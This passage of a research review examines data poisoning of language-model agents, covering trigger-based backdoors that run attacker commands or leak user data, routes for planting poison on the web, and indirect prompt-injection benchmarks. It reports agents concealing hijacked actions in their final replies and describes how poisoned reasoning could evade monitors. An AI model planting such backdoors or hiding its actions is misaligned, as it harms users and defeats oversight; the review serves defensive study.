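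Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something like a fact, which the model can apply in formats the poison didn't include. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the declarations also came in more styles (50, against 20 for demonstrations). Filtering the training data for fake conversations would miss the declarations, the more effective kind of poison.

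### The controls

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model otherwise behaves normally. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command. When the researchers removed the rare string from the tasks that had contained it, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. Clean models never issued the command, even with a trigger present, but this was almost certain in advance because they had never seen the attacker's web address.

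The poison did not make the models noticeably worse either, so a buyer who tested only for ability would not detect it. On general tests after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. On command-line requests, the poisoned models chose the right first word 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model.

The prompts with a file path are requests to set something up, and in a published example the user asks for a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. Hu and colleagues report no control test that keeps these requests but changes the company's name in the path. The poisoned model might also use the attacker's script for other companies' setup requests, which would make the backdoor less selective but more dangerous.

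The same difference complicates the comparison between the triggers. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed all requests to download or install anything. The file path's much higher success rate may be due partly to easier tasks and partly to a better trigger.

### What 32 tries mean

In the headline figure of 92.7%, a prompt counts as a success if the attacker's command appears in at least one of 32 responses. The researchers argue that this is appropriate because an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who wants to get into a large company by any route. For a user who makes one request, the relevant figure is the single-try success rate, which is about 51% for the file path and 1.8% for the rare string.

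The two measures together also show how the successes are distributed. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a minority of prompts, where the command appeared in about one response in six, while most prompts never produced it. An attacker who plants the rare string in an unsuitable place gains little by waiting for more agents to read it.

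Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. With the file path, the attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 24% to 84% of prompts, depending on the run. With the rare string, the range for the largest model was 4% to 20%. An attacker gets only one training run and can't choose one with a high success rate.

A success here means the model wrote the command. Another model judged that at least 94% of a sample of these commands would have run as written, but whether they would do damage depends on the harness. A sandbox that blocks downloads from unknown addresses would stop this payload.

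### Count or share

Poisoning a large training corpus is much easier if the attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If 250 documents are enough regardless of the corpus's size, one person could write them in a few weeks, or generate them with a model in minutes.

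For simple payloads, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. To separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size, Souly and colleagues trained the same model on half, normal and double amounts of data. The model began producing gibberish after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present. The outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

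The agent experiments give much less support. Hu and colleagues reduced the amount of poisoned data for their largest model, using the rare string as the trigger, and did one run at each level.

| Share of tokens | Poisoned documents | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
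| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The smallest dose of poisoned data contains roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model three times as large. In this experiment, the attack succeeded on 14 prompts in 1,000, with 32 tries at each. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so the backdoor probably exists but is very weak. This dose did better than one 20 times as large, most likely by chance.

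The difficulty of the behaviour is a more likely explanation for the gap than post-training. To produce gibberish, a model only has to stop writing coherently, whereas the attacker's command has to be exact and has to appear in the middle of an unrelated task. Post-training may also matter, since the gibberish models had none, but Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish could survive post-training when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned, or about a million tokens.

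Further runs used smaller doses and matched the amount of training data to each model's size. The attack never succeeded in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, including one with the file path and the largest model. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, it succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and, as above, 0.8% for the largest.

Neither theory predicts this pattern, because the number of poisoned documents was the same in all three cases and their share of the training data was highest in the smallest model, which did worst. The runs also differ in model size, amount of training data and random variation. Nobody can yet say how many documents it would take to plant this command in a commercial model, and the figure of 250 should not be applied to agents.

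Anthropic adds that the exact number may matter less than it seems, because attackers' main difficulty is getting any of their text into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

### How poison affects everything else

A theory from September 2026 deals with the share of poison, but it answers a different question. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison damages a model's predictions on clean text. They measured the relative increase in perplexity and found that it roughly follows a power law:

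Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a

Here ε is again the poisoned share, C is a constant, and a determines how quickly the damage grows. We should expect a to be 2, which means that doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is already at a minimum of the error, where the slope is zero, so a small move in any direction raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance.

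In their experiments, the exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues proved that the valley argument always gives whole-number exponents if the error changes smoothly with the amount of poison, so the fractional values need another explanation. They propose one based on the outsized influence that some rare examples have on learning. A learner can limit the influence of any one example, but a low limit throws away useful rare examples and a high one lets in more poison. The best limit depends on the amount of poison, and in their explanation this dependence produces the fractional exponents.

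In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, the exponent relating damage to the amount of poison also depends on how much data there is relative to the number of things to be learned. If q describes how rare the most influential examples are, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data and the number of things to be learned grow together, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so cutting the poison to an eighth would reduce the damage by a factor of 4 in the first case and about 23 in the second. Numerical evidence supports the hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in real language models, but it remains a hypothesis.

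The theory does not cover whether a backdoor works. General damage could depend on the share of poisoned data while a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, so the theory does not contradict Souly and colleagues. It is also little help in detecting a backdoor, because the experiments behind it used larger shares of poison than a backdoor needs, and the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned performed as well as clean ones.

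### Attackers who control the fine-tuning

Poisoning pretraining data is slow and uncertain. An attacker who can tamper with fine-tuning data has an easier job, because fine-tuning uses far less data and directly teaches the model how to act as an agent. BadAgent, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues, was one of the first to poison an agent's fine-tuning data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retraining the model on clean data hardly reduced BadAgent's success rate.

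The same survey describes a less direct way to poison training data. Developers often fine-tune agents on trajectories, which are records of every action an agent took in earlier tasks. If an attacker plants hostile material where those earlier agents worked, the records will contain the hostile actions it caused, and the developer will collect them without the attacker ever touching the data set. Some of these actions don't change the result. In one attack, the agent calls an untrusted service along the way but still gives the right answer, so a developer who checks only answers will miss it.

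Two studies from 2026 assume a more powerful attacker, who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a useful product. The first, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), built agents that leak stored information about their users. The trigger is a combination of ordinary words from a particular field, such as live-streaming or dementia care. When a question contains that combination, the agent answers it but also looks up what it has stored about the user, encodes it and sends it to the attacker in what appears to be a web search.

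The experiments used 2,500 training examples for each trigger, in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The agents made the leaking request in response to 94% to 99% of questions that contained the trigger. With triggers of two or more words, they made it in response to at most 0.3% of 5,000 general questions. General questions are an easy test, because false alarms could be more frequent on questions from the same field as the trigger. A streamer who uses the assistant every day, for example, would often ask about streaming.

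The attacker's server can also send replies that lead the agent to ask the user for more personal details. Zhang and Pei estimate that the attacker could collect nearly eight of ten personal details in five exchanges. This is an upper limit, because they calculated it from the success rate of single exchanges and assumed that the user always answers. The filters they tested inspect incoming web content, not the outgoing requests that leak the data. Preventing an agent from sending web requests after it has read private memory would block the leak.

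### Backdoors in coding agents

The second study, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), is the most realistic test so far of a backdoor in a coding agent. It used two models that already had full post-training, Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and ran them on multi-step tasks in three common harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Pi). The trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, such as a file. The payload was a tool call that deleted the project's files, reported the user's commands to the attacker or opened the machine to remote control.

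They fine-tuned the models on about 2,400 correctly solved tasks, plus poisoned versions of some of them. Each poisoned example had a clean twin, the same task without the trigger, so that the model would learn that only the trigger should set off the payload. They then tested the agents on five open-source projects that were not in the training data.

The attack never succeeded on these projects when the number of poisoned examples was 10% or less of the number of clean ones. At 25%, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and payload, and at 50%, it succeeded in 84% to 95%. Because the clean twins add to the training data, poisoned examples made up about 17% and 25% of the final data at these two levels. False alarms were rare, and at least five of the six attacks at each level had none.

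The experiment kept the amount of clean data the same, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together. The 10% level is about 240 examples and the 25% level about 600. The experiment therefore can't show that coding agents are safe as long as poison makes up less than a tenth of the fine-tuning data. If the number matters rather than the share, as in the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, an attacker could hide 600 examples in a much larger collection.

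The backdoor also depended on the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. The poisoned examples included a sentence of reasoning that mentioned the trigger and the decision to run the payload. When the researchers left these sentences out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% in the smaller model and from 84% to zero in the larger. An earlier method, adapted from BadAgent, did equally badly. For now, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could therefore detect the attack. Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models wrote reasoning that didn't reveal the attack, and they expect that an attacker could combine the two methods.

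Fine-tuning made the agents worse at ordinary work, which might have warned users. The researchers repaired some of this with a short period of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for solving them. The smaller model's score on a terminal benchmark fell from 31% to 24% after the attack, then rose to 36% after the repair, while the attack's success rate rose slightly to 96%. The comparison slightly favours the attacked model, because the original model did not get the extra practice. The larger model did not fully recover. Its score on a benchmark of real software bugs fell from 54% to 47% and stayed there. Most of the remaining gap came from tasks that ran out of time.

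A published model can be run in any harness. The attack worked best in Claude Code, which the researchers had used to produce the training examples, with average success rates of 97% and 91% for the two models. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, and 37% and 63% in Codex, which formats commands differently. The researchers could restrict the attack to one harness by making the presence of a certain tool part of the trigger. Without that tool, the success rate was zero. A company that tests a downloaded model in one harness and uses it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

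### Larger models and subtler payloads

The leading commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. The largest model with poisoned pretraining had 13 billion parameters and produced gibberish, and the largest that issued a harmful command had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect bigger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in all their main declaration experiments. But they trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. This difference in training data per parameter could explain part of the trend.

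Commercial training also differs in kind from the training in these studies. Many developers add a phase between pretraining and post-training that focuses on high-quality data, and nobody knows how this phase would affect a backdoor. The reinforcement learning in these studies was also short. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on 200 single-step tasks, and the agents matched the reference command exactly only about 12% of the time. A more capable agent might carry out a planted command more reliably, or it might recognise that the command makes no sense in its task.

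The other open question is whether poisoned pretraining data alone can make a coding agent introduce small security flaws tailored to each project's code. No experiment described here has done this. The attacks on agents planted a fixed command or a fixed sequence of tool calls, which a model can memorise and a monitor can look for. The code-suggestion attacks came closer, but they relied on a few known insecure patterns. *Sleeper Agents* produced vulnerable code more generally, but with an attacker who controlled the fine-tuning. Tailored flaws would be more worrying than a fixed payload, and a sandbox would do little to prevent them because a coding agent has to be able to edit code.

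## Measurements of the web: does poison reach training sets?

In the training experiments, researchers added the poison to the training data themselves. A real attacker has to publish it on the web, and it reaches a training set only if a crawler (a program that collects web pages) saves the page, the developer's software extracts the poisoned part, and no filter removes it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases roughly two billion pages at a time, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab, part of the US think tank Atlantic Council.

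### Expired domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to reduce this uncertainty. The first exploits training sets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, mostly of captioned images, which each user downloads afresh. An attacker can buy expired domains that are still on a list and serve poisoned content from them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large sets. The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten sets, served no images, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

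The second way uses the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers download. Wikipedia makes a snapshot twice a month by working through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within half an hour when it will reach an article, and edit the article just before. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot still keeps the edit. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that, without bans or limits on rapid editing, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

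They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none. Neither route reaches much of the text that language models learn from. Common Crawl distributes saved pages, so buying a domain later doesn't change an existing release. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training corpus (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

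### From a comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues studied how poison could reach training sets through comment sections on ordinary websites. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that an attacker can comment on a crawled page, that the comment survives conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

| Stage | Share that passes | Evidence |
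|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | Scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | Simulated comments in saved pages |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | The same pages, run through Dolma 3's filters |

The simulated comments were questions with answers, 37.5 words long on average, which the researchers put in place of real comments. The last stage combines three filters. Rules on matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training set is therefore

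0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

If the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, the number of pages to try is

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000

An automated program could do this. Most attempts would end immediately because the page has no comment system, so the attacker would post only 6,000 to 7,000 comments.

### Assumptions behind the estimate

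Only the 3.4% figure comes from counting content on real pages. Graf and colleagues tested automated posting on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, rather than on live websites. They used the default settings, which allow anonymous comments.

Several assumptions favour the attacker. HALFLIFE treats every page with a comment system as open, but in a separate count only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) had a form that accepts comments without an account. Correcting for this alone raises the number of pages an attacker would have to try to about 820,000. The estimate also assumes that the crawler visits the page after the attacker has posted, and that no spam filter or moderator removes the comment first.

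But an attacker doesn't have to choose pages at random. Dolma 3's filters are public, so an attacker could run them on a page before commenting and skip the page if it fails. Rewording the comment seems to help less. Having GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival.

The weakest part of the calculation is the figure of 250 documents. The documents in that experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the training set, which means trying to post on some six million pages. Comment spam is a plausible way to plant a backdoor that outputs gibberish, but a poor way to plant one that runs a command, which needs far more poisoned documents. The attack by Hu and colleagues worked well with about 500,000,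 which at HALFLIFE's rate would require attempts on more than 370 million pages, nearly a fifth of a Common Crawl release.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but those that advertising networks place automatically don't work as a route into training sets. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and these advertisements load only when the code runs. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. When they opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements loaded in a separate frame that kept their text out of the page, and none of the text that did appear came from an advertiser. They did not study sponsored articles, which a publisher approves.

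Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages with GPT-4o-mini, the rewriting removed nearly all the crude poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of pages, and the trigger of a backdoor for harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But a planted claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting may be less effective against backdoor rules in ordinary prose, such as those Hu and colleagues used, although it could still change the web address, which must be exact for the command to work.

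### Do larger models resist poison?

Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned data. The poison favoured one name in a pair, for example Citroën over Renault, and had no trigger. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

With 0.1% poison, this preference rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in models of every size. Fine-tuning on clean examples then removed much of the effect, and more of it in larger models. About 40% of the shift (7.4 points) remained in the smallest model and under 15% (2.6 points) in the largest. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the backdoor worked better in larger models after clean post-training.

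| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | General preference, no trigger | Exact command after a trigger |
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Training data | About 40 tokens per parameter | 100 billion tokens for every model |
| Poison at 0.1% | 40 short texts per experiment, repeated | About 500,000 different documents |
| Measure | Which name the model finds likelier | At least one harmful command in 32 tries |

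Neither the amount of poison nor the measure used explains the conflicting results. In the brand experiment, the amount of poison grew with model size, from about 2.6 million tokens to 52 million, yet less of the effect survived in the larger models. In the command experiment, the amount stayed the same, but success still rose with model size, including the success rate on a single try.

The behaviour is a more likely explanation. Clean fine-tuning examples never contain a secret trigger, but they may well contain balanced answers to questions about which of two things is better, and a larger model may learn to give such answers more consistently. Variety could also matter, because only forty texts were repeated to fill 52 million tokens in the largest model's data. The model saw each text tens of thousands of times and may have learned the wording more than the opinion.

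Nobody has tested both behaviours in the same models, so neither trend can safely be applied to commercial models. The decline with size is also less clear at lower doses. With 0.001% poison, the shift before fine-tuning grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, while the shift remaining after fine-tuning varied between 1.5 and 4.2 points with no steady trend. In the earlier experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, planted opinions had a measurable effect after post-training.

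### Attempts to seed the web

The best-documented campaign that may be aimed at models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles. DFRLab found 37 of its English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 one year later. The sites help crawlers by publishing a directory of their pages. DFRLab could not test the effect on a model because the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the articles were published.

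DFRLab tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening sentence of an article and asking it to continue. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model did not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that being in the archive does not guarantee being in the training data. That is true, but this test can't show that the pages were missing from the training data, because models do not memorise everything they learn from.

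DFRLab also cites the 250-document result as a reason for concern about propaganda, but 250 articles making a political claim may have no noticeable effect. Unlike a rare trigger, a political subject is also covered in the rest of the training data, which can outweigh those articles.

Reports that chatbots repeat Pravda's claims are weaker evidence of poisoned training than they seem. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of responses (reported in Meduza, 2025). But many chatbots search the web before answering, and a search can return a Pravda page that the model never saw in training. In *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) attribute chatbots' references to Pravda to information gaps, where few better sources cover the question, rather than to manipulation.

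Timing can help to show whether a chatbot's false claim came from training data or live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, this was almost certainly live search, since developers do not retrain their models overnight. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), but its reported success, a false story about Donald Trump's death, also appeared in an AI search summary. Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed bad data to AI companies' crawlers, but its effect on models is unknown.

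The strongest evidence that published text changes models comes from Chinese state media, though perhaps nobody intended that effect. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training corpus with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, and found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese part. Commercial models could complete 3% to almost 10% of distinctive phrases from such news, which suggests that they had trained on it.

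The researchers then gave a 13-billion-parameter model further training on the scripted news. After 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. This is good evidence that training on scripted news causes more favourable answers, but the researchers added the articles after the original pretraining, so the experiment does not measure the articles' influence within a full training corpus.

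Smaller languages are more exposed. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media supplied 0.19% of English pages in the FineWeb corpus in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages in its multilingual counterpart. Publishers can make the mix worse by blocking crawlers. The share of English state-media pages from outlets under government editorial control reached 93% in 2025, and Li and colleagues attribute the latest rise to blocking by independent outlets.

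### Filtering and provenance records

The simplest filter is a list of banned sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. Such lists miss copies on unlisted sites, and only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from a known government or news domain.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters that judge the text would have to catch almost all the poison, and that backdoor rules in ordinary prose give them little to detect. How much a filter must catch depends on the payload, so an imperfect filter could prevent the more dangerous attack but not the cruder one. If a filter removed 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who had placed 25,000 gibberish documents would still have 250, enough for the backdoor. The same filter would reduce the 500,000 documents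 behind the harmful command to 5,000, and in the largest model the rare trigger hardly worked even with 50,000.

Graf and colleagues suggest countering poisoned comments by removing all comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. Developers could also compare versions of a page from different crawls and treat new comments as suspect. These measures would discard some useful text, and the researchers have not tested them.

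A provenance record shows where each item came from and whether it has changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each item in a list of links. If a new owner of the domain substitutes another image, the hash no longer matches and the download program discards the image. Six of the ten sets they studied adopted such hashes. However, harmless changes such as resizing an image also alter the hash, so many usable images are discarded. In one set, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

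A hash also can't show that the original page was free of poison. If a crawler saves a page with a poisoned comment, the poisoned version will pass the hash check. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot back and applying later corrections from trusted editors. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would let the snapshot catch 90% of reverted edits instead of 50%. Common Crawl has no comparable group of editors for the whole web.

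### Scanning finished models

If poison gets through, a developer can try to weaken it or find it in the finished model. Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that preliminary evidence suggests further training on clean data weakens poison. But the command backdoor survived clean post-training, so developers can't count on this.

Finding a backdoor is hard because the tester doesn't know the trigger, and the poisoned agents passed ordinary tests. Even a tester who guessed the rare string would usually miss the backdoor if they tried it only once. Giving a model the start of a document, as DFRLab did, can reveal memorised poison, but only if the tester already suspects that document.

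A scanner could instead look for signs of a backdoor in the model's weights or internal activity. To trust a clean result, a developer would need to know how often the scanner finds backdoors from poisoned pretraining, including those with ordinary file paths as triggers. Hu and colleagues report no such test on their models. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which can be done without knowing the trigger.

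## Competitions and benchmarks: how often running agents are hijacked

An attacker can still hijack an agent whose model learned from clean data, through what the agent reads while it works. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a running agent an ordinary task, planting hostile text where the agent will read it, and recording what it does. These tests assume that the attacker can get the text in front of the agent, much as the training experiments assumed that the poison would reach the training data.

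### How a hijacking test works

A test needs a user task, planted text, a harmful goal and a rule for counting success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. One of the emails is an advertisement that an attacker wrote. The attacker wants the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. A program checks whether the assistant marked the deadline email as read, and a language model then scores whether the reply conceals what happened. The attack counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

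AgentDojo, a benchmark with more than 900 combinations of user tasks and harmful goals, uses only programs to judge the outcome. They inspect the simulated mailbox or bank account after the agent has finished. AgentDojo also records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that can't do anything is hard to hijack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that the small model Gemma3-4B resisted attacks better than the similar-sized Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at ordinary tasks, which may partly explain its resistance.

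The same results can produce very different success rates. Suppose ten attackers each make ten attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. If all the successes come from four scenarios, the rate per scenario is 40%. If they fall in eight of the 100 pairings of an attacker with a scenario, an attacker who makes ten attempts at a scenario succeeds at least once 8% of the time.

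The rate per attempt is useful to a company worried about a stray hostile email. The rate per scenario shows how many of an agent's jobs have a weakness somebody can find. A company that expects a determined attacker needs the rate for persistent attackers, which rises with the number of attempts. It can't calculate that rate from the 2% rate per attempt, since ten independent attempts at 2% would give 18%, not 8%.

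### The public competition

Gray Swan, a security company, hosted a large three-week public test of indirect prompt injection with a prize pool of $40,000. Several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it. The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attempts succeeded.

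The models' names were hidden, but participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That description fits how much participants knew, but it doesn't account for differences in skill. The average includes beginners' failures and rough drafts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert could do much better than the average.

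Attacks succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt was highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rates per scenario were much higher. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%). Successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, so participants did not appear to be running out of attacks.

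Agents that called tools directly were the most vulnerable, with a rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard and 2.5% for coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which the researchers suggest may resemble the models' safety training more closely. Participants also divided their effort unevenly, so the differences may not reflect the type of agent alone.

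### How often agents hid the hijack

The published success rates leave out many harmful actions, because in nearly all the scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also concealed the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases. For the three Claude models, that share was 42% for Haiku 4.5, 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's published success rate was 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

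Some scenarios also required the reply to mislead the user in a particular way, so these shares don't measure concealment alone. They still show that reading an agent's final reply is a poor way to notice a hijack. Even a reply that discloses what the agent did may come too late, because a user can cancel a meeting that the agent should not have booked but can't take back a file it has sent.

### Transfer between models

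To test whether attacks work across models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but those that had beaten a weaker model seldom worked on more resistant ones. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts against the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

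Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on resistant models exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that we should expect an attack that works on the most resistant model to work on less resistant ones, even if the models have different flaws. Either way, attackers can refine their text against one resistant model and then use it widely.

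One participant wrote a template that, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. Most other tricks gave little advantage. Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, compared with an average of 3.2%.

### Automated attackers

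Human attackers are slow and expensive, so Hofer and colleagues tested two automated methods, TAP and GCG, on 80 pairs of user task and harmful goal from AgentDojo. In TAP, an attacking model writes several injections, a judge scores how the target reacts, and the attacking model revises the best injections. GCG repeatedly swaps tokens in a string of near-gibberish, using the target's weights to choose the swaps.

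TAP worked better than GCG even though it needs no access to the model's weights. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in about 45% of trials, compared with 24% for GCG. In a smaller comparison, choosing GCG's token swaps at random did at least as well as using the weights to choose them. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore weak protection if attackers can send the model unlimited queries.

GPT-5 was much more resistant. When TAP wrote one injection for many tasks, it succeeded in 4.7% of trials, but it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs within four attack runs. The researchers tried each injection six times, and the 30% must include those repeats, because four single tries at 4.7% could cover at most 18.8% of the pairs. When TAP wrote a separate injection for each task, it succeeded in almost the same share of trials (4.5%) but on only about 14% of the pairs, so its successes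 were concentrated on fewer tasks and were more reliable there.

Success depended heavily on the quality of the attacking model. The general-purpose injections succeeded against GPT-5 in 4.7% of trials when GPT-5 was the attacker, and in 0.4% when the attacker was the smaller GPT-5-mini. They never succeeded against GPT-5 in travel booking, a domain the researchers had left out when developing them.

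Commands that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 fitted in with the user's task. That makes them harder to filter out, because they look like text the agent ought to read.

Attacks developed on a small model rarely worked on the leading ones. GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in less than 2% of trials on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models. In the competition, too, attacks on weak models rarely worked on resistant ones.

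### Rates for newer models

Developers usually publish their own test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with an automated attacker and with text hidden in material that agents process.

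Both models also appear in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | FrontierBreach | 10.0% |
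| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierBreach | 33.3% |

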